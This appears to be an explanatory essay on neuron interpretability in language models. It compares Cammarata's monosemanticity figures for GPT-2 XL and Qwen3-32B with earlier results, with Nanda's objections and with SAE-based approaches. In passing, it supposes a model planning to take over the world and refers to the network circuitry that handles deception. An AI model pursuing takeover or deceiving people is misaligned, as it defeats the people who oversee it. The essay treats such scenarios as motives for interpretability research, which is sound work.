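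He then examined GPT-2 XL, a language model with 307,200 neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. His essay, which Zvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes at length, also gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, counting each neuron's two "poles" separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

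Sampling error from using 500 neurons is small, at about four percentage points either way. The larger problem is that the 2023 and 2026 studies measured different things, and Zvi warns against treating the change as a like-for-like improvement. In the 2023 study, described in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each neuron and a program scored it. Just over 1,000 explanations, covering about 0.3% of the neurons, scored at least 0.8, so the 1.7% figure presumably reflects a lower threshold. The 2026 figure comes from a judgement, made with the help of modern AI tools, about whether a neuron's activity has one central theme.

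That judgement is open to interpretation. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and counts the neuron as having one meaning that branched, but someone else might count three. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a method that splits a single neuron's activity into separate clusters, such as words for causes and uses of prepositions, and explains each one. Researchers using the two approaches could agree about every activation of the same neuron and still report different numbers of meanings.

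Some of Cammarata's examples are harder to dismiss. One neuron in a frontier model fired on "pr", but also on scrambled web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. He hadn't known this when he proposed the theme, and a label invented to fit a list of examples would be unlikely to predict it.

Nanda is not persuaded that the findings change much. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, in IBTimes UK, reports that he finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also told the Hindustan Times that even if people understood part of what each neuron does, a complete picture would be hard to guarantee. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for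 socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so labelling every neuron would leave nearly all combinations unexamined.

His caution about labels has a precedent. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, features that had seemed precise often turned out to be vague. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. Automatically written descriptions can score well even on a network with random weights. Applying Cammarata's procedure to such a network would show how much of the 70% reflects learned structure.

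The findings do bear on uniqueness in one respect. A trained network has only one set of neurons, whereas different SAEs divide the same activations in different ways. The neurons' axes are also not arbitrary, because a layer's output depends on them. Suppose a layer sets negative values to zero, so that (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the values become (√2, 0), which the layer leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The final embedding is different, because any invertible linear map there can leave the output unchanged.

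Independent evidence suggests that neurons are also practical units to work with. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do, and they used these neurons to trace circuits. If this holds up, researchers can avoid the instability of SAEs in MLP layers. It would not show that superposition is absent, because superposition is distinct from polysemanticity in neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that stores two concepts in directions at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, even though their directions do not overlap.

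Once the units are fixed, researchers still have to establish what they mean and how they work together. Méloux and colleagues also took the neurons of their XOR network as given, and still found many conflicting explanations. A label such as "V shape" describes what makes a neuron fire, and the evidence for it is correlational. Researchers would have to intervene on the neuron to learn what it contributes to the output.

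Cammarata's most relevant argument for uniqueness is that explaining some neurons helps to explain others. Each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons around it, like a piece in a jigsaw puzzle, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part that deals with deception. This is plausible, though in the small networks of Méloux and colleagues, learning more tasks narrowed down the possible explanations only up to a point. Cammarata also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what the field needs, but he calls this highly speculative. A direct test would be for separate teams to label the same network and predict the effects of the same interventions. If their labels differed but their predictions agreed, the ambiguity would be harmless for those interventions. If their predictions differed, the results would show which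 labels to reject.
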